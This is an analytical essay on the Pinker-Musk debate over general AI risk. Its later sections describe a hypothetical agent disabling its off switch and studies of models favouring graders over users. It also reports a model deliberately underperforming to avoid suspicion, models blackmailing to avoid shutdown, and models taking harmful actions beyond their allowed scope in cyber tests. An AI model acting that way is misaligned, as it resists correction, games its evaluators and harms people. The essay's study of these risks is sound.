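Pinker could answer the correlation alone by saying that newer models, like expensive cars, have more of everything. The detail about training is harder for him to explain. An engineer who improves a car's engine doesn't also get a better sound system, but a company that trains a larger model on more text seems to get skills it never set out to teach. Tesla's cars got better at driving for years without gaining any skill at translation. If the two sorts of software differ in kind, these unplanned skills are probably the difference.

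Pinker returned to the dispute on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opens with the extermination scene from "AI 2027" and observes that 2027, which "AI 2027" had named as the single most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he concedes that its median dates were later. He cites Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismissed such numbers as "moods with decimal points" and still held that intelligence is a mechanism, not an elixir. According to Robbins, Pinker also saw the machines' need for chips and electricity made by people as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expected people to hand over the power themselves. She would ask Alexander, "Smarter at what?"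 In her scorecard, both men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

Brock takes up the same question by looking at how intelligence is measured. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. He compares this to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a good reason to distrust any chart that converts model generations into equal steps of intelligence. But Alexander's argument doesn't need equal steps. Diamond scratches corundum whatever the size of the gap, and a machine could likewise outdo people even if no one could measure by how much. His argument does require the various abilities to rise more or less together, which is an empirical question.

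### How general the models of 2026 are

There is now a lot of evidence that AI systems can do many kinds of work. Williams, a writer who describes himself as a skeptic of imminent superintelligence, lists what they did in 2026. They found thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Skilled forecasters had not expected such fast progress. In a 2022 tournament, a group of them gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. Neither AlphaGo nor the software in a 2018 Tesla could have attempted any of this work.

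A system with broad abilities can still have large gaps, as Pinker's "contraption of gadgets" would lead us to expect. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and wants better ways of measuring what it can do. But a system with uneven abilities is different from one with a single ability. Pinker expected a separate gadget for each problem, and one system now handles a great many problems. Williams, who names Pinker as a responsible skeptic, thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that believers in superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale.

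### What driving software takes from general models

In 2022, Pinker used driving itself as evidence. He wrote that it has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output, and that he would have expected machines to surpass people at it years earlier. But success still seemed years or decades away, and the progress so far had come from "enormous engineering ingenuity specifically directed at the problem". Aaronson thought that the best prototypes, such as those of Waymo, Google's sister company, were already nearly as safe as human drivers within a mapped city. Aaronson was closer to being right. Waymo's researchers later compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

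Pinker was right about the engineering at the time, but the methods have since moved toward those of general AI. In early 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written rules in its city driving software with a neural network trained on video of people driving. That network is still narrow because it is trained only to drive. Waymo went further that October with an experimental system called EMMA. Its researchers trained Gemini, Google's general language model, which also handles images, to turn camera pictures into a planned path. EMMA writes the path as text, so it can draw on Gemini's existing knowledge of the world. The researchers acknowledged that it could take in only a few frames at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors and needed a lot of compute.

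By the end of 2025, Waymo was describing robotaxis in which a fast network processes sensor data and a second model, trained with the help of Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. The specialized parts still do most of the driving, as Pinker might have expected. But a general model can evidently become part of a car's software, and Musk did not allow for that overlap in his tweet. This doesn't contradict his claim that the 2018 car was different in kind from general AI.

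### Musk on both sides of the line

Pinker charged Musk with inconsistency, arguing that a man who feared AI would stop building self-driving cars. But Musk could build the cars and fear general AI without contradiction if the cars did nothing to bring it closer. In 2018 the connection was weak. Tesla paid for AI chips and competed for researchers, and in 2017 it had hired Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI, which if anything moved talent from general AI to cars. By January 2022 Musk saw a closer link. He wrote on Twitter that Tesla's AI might play a role in general AI because it trains against the outside world. The hardware is certainly interchangeable. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send thousands of chips meant for Tesla to his social network X and xAI instead.

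By 2023, the charge that Musk was not acting on his own warnings about AI no longer depended on self-driving cars. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. The six months would have ended by then, and Grok's model was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not strictly break the pause he had asked for. But he had asked others to hold back while he prepared to catch up with them. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, aims to build the general AI that he had told Pinker to worry about.

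Musk has given two reasons for starting xAI. At its launch in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so it was better to take part and try to do it well. He also said that an AI built to seek the truth and understand the universe would probably spare humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

The first reason is coherent. Someone who can't stop a race may reduce the danger by entering it, if his entry is safer than the others and doesn't speed them all up. xAI's conduct makes it hard to accept that it meets those conditions. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the next day the company launched its next model without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish. It didn't add one until August.

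Pinker accused Musk of not believing his own warnings, but the evidence since then fits better with Musk believing them and building AI anyway. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and Musk's warnings of 2014 fit that pattern. His estimates of the risk have also stayed high. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%.

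## Would a general AI pursue dangerous goals?

Musk's estimate that AI has a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity depends on how a powerful machine would use its power. In his tweet to Pinker, he attributed the danger to general AI's "open-ended utility function", a scoring rule under which the job is never done. Two ideas older than the tweet explain why such a rule could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm.

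### Goals and means

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper and defended it again in *Superintelligence*, the book Musk had recommended. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal pursued for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could have the goal of curing malaria or of counting blades of grass. The thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely a machine is to have a bad goal. But if it is true, we can't expect a machine to share our values merely because it is intelligent.

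The other idea is instrumental convergence. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources as means to those goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. In his example, a chess-playing robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if it has no fear of death or urge to dominate anyone.

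In June 2020, Pinker debated Stuart Russell, whom he had once listed among the experts unworried by AI, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He accepted orthogonality, calling it a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's old distinction between what we want and how we reason about getting it. But he thought it fallacious to conclude that an intelligent system must preserve itself. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution built it to protect the colony.

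The bee is a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system puts its own survival first, but Omohundro's claim is weaker. He treats survival as a means to a goal, so a system has no reason to survive when dying serves its goal better. The iPhone is a poor test of this because it doesn't compare possible actions.

### A machine that delivers parcels

Imagine a machine that scores 1 for each parcel it delivers and has 10 to deliver. There is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off after the fifth. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

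0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5

It could also disable the switch. That takes as long as one delivery, so it would then deliver 9 parcels for certain. Since 9 is more than 7.5, it disables the switch.

This scoring rule doesn't include survival or power, and it isn't open-ended, because the job finishes at 10 parcels. The problem can therefore arise without the open-ended utility function Musk named. But the machine must be able to keep itself on. A car whose software can only steer and brake can't prevent a shutdown, even if staying on might improve its score. This supports Musk's contrast between a car and general AI, but the difference here is in the range of actions, not the utility function.

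Suppose the designer now subtracts 2 points for disabling the switch. That plan falls to 7, and the machine leaves the switch alone. Pinker argues that engineers routinely set several conditions like this so that no single aim takes over. The penalty works here only because the designer thought of the switch. If the machine could block the owner's way to the switch with a stack of parcels, again giving up one delivery, that plan would score 9, because the penalty doesn't cover stacking parcels.

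Which choice scores higher also depends on the number of parcels. Suppose there are *n* parcels and a 50% chance that the owner stops the machine halfway. The machine then scores 0.75*n* on average if it leaves the switch alone. If it disables the switch, it scores *n* − 1 without the penalty and *n* − 3 with it.

| Job | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parcels, no penalty | 7.5 | 9 |
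| 10 parcels, penalty of 2 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 20 parcels, penalty of 2 | 15 | 17 |

The penalty for tampering stops working once there are more than 12 parcels. This is why it matters that Musk called a general AI's utility function "open-ended." If a goal has no end, like maximizing human happiness, the AI can always gain more by staying on, so any fixed penalty will eventually be too small. A designer could forbid tampering outright instead of penalizing it, but would still have to define tampering.

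### Brakes and the route to the airport

Pinker gave his fullest answer to the tweet in October 2018, on Lex Fridman's podcast, after Fridman, who worked on self-driving cars, read it aloud. Pinker called the tweet "intemperate" and said that the distinction between special-purpose AI and "so called general AI" was irrelevant, because engineers design every system to balance several goals. They want a car to go fast, but they also install brakes. If they program a car to take the shortest route to the airport, it won't drive in a straight line through people, trees and fences, because that isn't what anyone means by the shortest route. He thought this was even more true of a general AI.

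Pinker's airport example shows less than he wanted. Route-planning software searches a map of roads that has no route through a fence, so it can avoid the fence without working out what the passenger means. It behaves well because somebody prepared a short list of options, and a general AI would be useful largely because nobody had to prepare such a list.

Pinker also relied on engineers to test a system before giving it control, as he had in the book. He told Fridman that if this engineering culture changed radically, "then I would worry", but he saw no sign of that. He accepted that some engineers would be irresponsible, and wanted regulation and legal liability to restrain them. Fridman agreed, and found it a little offensive to suggest that people in his field would forget about safety.

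### Pinker and Russell in June 2020

Russell's argument applied even if engineers were careful. He blamed what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine optimizes it. He accepted some responsibility because the first three editions of his textbook had taught this model.

Russell argued that adding more goals doesn't solve the problem, because any set of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave things out. Lists of what people value never include the color of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. If a huge change in something unlisted brings a small gain in something listed, an optimizer's score still rises, because only the gain counts. Russell said that an optimizer will therefore typically push the unlisted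 things to extreme values.

Pinker answered that the frightening stories all involve a single goal, and that nobody was investing in "super-optimizers" with the power to kidnap people for cancer experiments. He conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". Russell invited him to write out the correct objective for a superintelligent AI, so that others could look for ways it would fail. Pinker offered none, because he thinks people should build tools for specific problems and never a machine that needs such an objective. His position is coherent, but it is advice about what to build, and several companies are trying to build general AI anyway.

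They also disagreed about testing. Russell recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations without finding a flaw in how it did division (he mistakenly said multiplication). To test a superhuman AI, he argued, engineers would have to simulate all the ways it might use the world to reach its objective. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for the testers to predict, it is also too complicated for the machine to master, so the machine will make plenty of stupid mistakes. This was probably his best reply of the debate. It is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI's plans all work flawlessly, but a machine that understands the world badly can still do great damage.

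Russell gave a real example of a wrong objective from an online exchange with Yann LeCun of Facebook. LeCun had dismissed the risk, saying that only very stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the rate at which users click on what a feed offers them. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the incorrect objective. Either side can cite this exchange, because Facebook deployed the wrong objective to a vast number of people but later noticed and replaced it.

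Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, Russell also compared the fossil fuel industry to an algorithm that maximizes profit and ignores everything else. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. But damage that nobody pays for is an example of what Russell meant by an item missing from the objective, so they disagreed less on this than it seemed.

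More broadly, Pinker objected to how people prioritize risks. He said that if a tiny probability of extinction justified any amount of effort, we should also guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would dismiss the gerbils so quickly if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them.

Neither Russell nor Pinker was predicting doom. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because there would probably be early warnings, and people would then either fix the problem or restrict further development. He expected superintelligence by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. Both men also thought that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, was reaching its limits or soon would unless researchers combined it with older ideas. OpenAI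 published GPT-3 within weeks of the episode, and the models that followed it went far beyond the limits either man had expected. This weakens Russell's reassurance as well as Pinker's, because early warnings help only if people have time to act on them.

Russell's own remedy was a machine that knows it doesn't know what people want. Return to the parcels, and suppose the owner reaches for the switch only when further deliveries would do harm, at −1 each. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it still expects 7.5. If it disables the switch, half the time it delivers 9 useful parcels, and half the time it delivers 5 useful ones and 4 harmful ones:

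0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 5

The machine needs no penalty to make it leave the off switch alone, because it treats the owner reaching for it as information about its goal. Russell admitted that this approach could also fail, because people's preferences can change, and it might be easier for a machine to alter them than to satisfy them.

### What trained models pursue

Musk and Pinker both spoke as if somebody chooses a machine's goal and installs it, but the developers of language models don't write a utility function into them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with high scores during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned instead to run to the right,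 where the coin had always been.

One thing that always goes along with a high score is the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set out to measure how far models pursue that approval instead of what users or developers want. Ordinary tests can't show the difference, because the two aims produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what people intended. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, put the two into conflict. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned, for instance, that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared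 them:

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model's choices favor the grader. The code runs the same with either kind of quotation mark, so there is little other reason for the model to switch. To check the method, the researchers tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party or another. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for each model.

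They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed less. Another test made the model choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time after learning that graders reward finished tasks, and 24% of the time after learning that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

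OpenAI had not asked for a model whose honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward. This supports Russell's worry and weakens Pinker's advice not to give a machine a stupid goal, because nobody gave the model this one. But pleasing a grader is a much narrower goal than an open-ended one that covers the whole world, and these tests do not show a model seeking power. Pinker could also argue that o3 without safety training is unfinished, like a car that has not yet been fitted with brakes.

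Højmark and colleagues doubt that the safeguards would be reliable. Safety training also uses a grader, so a model may learn only what the grader rewards in each setting. Tests have the same weakness. In one case where the researchers presented GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, with a conflict between grader and user, the model treated it as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Pinker's rule that engineers test a system before trusting it depends on the system behaving the same way after the tests.

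### Harmful shortcuts

Some models have also acted much like the parcel machine. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. The researchers constructed these situations, so the experiments show that the behavior is possible but give little evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use.

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Pinker had told Fridman that engineers test systems before connecting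 them to anything important, but this harm happened during a test.

Four other incidents are weaker evidence about goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that believed this had some reason to think nobody would be hurt. Still, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents the company knew of at the time partly to poor security and partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

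This behavior is close to what Pinker called artificial stupidity. He also predicted that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. But Anthropic has built a model that sometimes behaves this way, and the institute gave it a modest amount of power by connecting it to the internet.

Other failures don't resemble the relentless pursuit of a goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, which a machine determined to fill the universe with paperclips would not do. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports on an experiment in which errors by several models from 2025 became more random, and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as the tasks got harder. The experimenters suggested that future AI catastrophes might resemble industrial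 accidents. The blogger thinks this conclusion is premature, but it fits Pinker's expectation of error and stupidity better than it fits Bostrom's thought experiment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice, and unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. METR then examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

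Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

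The verdict on the models of mid-2026 favors Pinker, but the reason for it is closer to Musk's view, because a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability is safe in the way a 2018 Tesla was, whatever its goals. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on its evidence about their goals, which Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.
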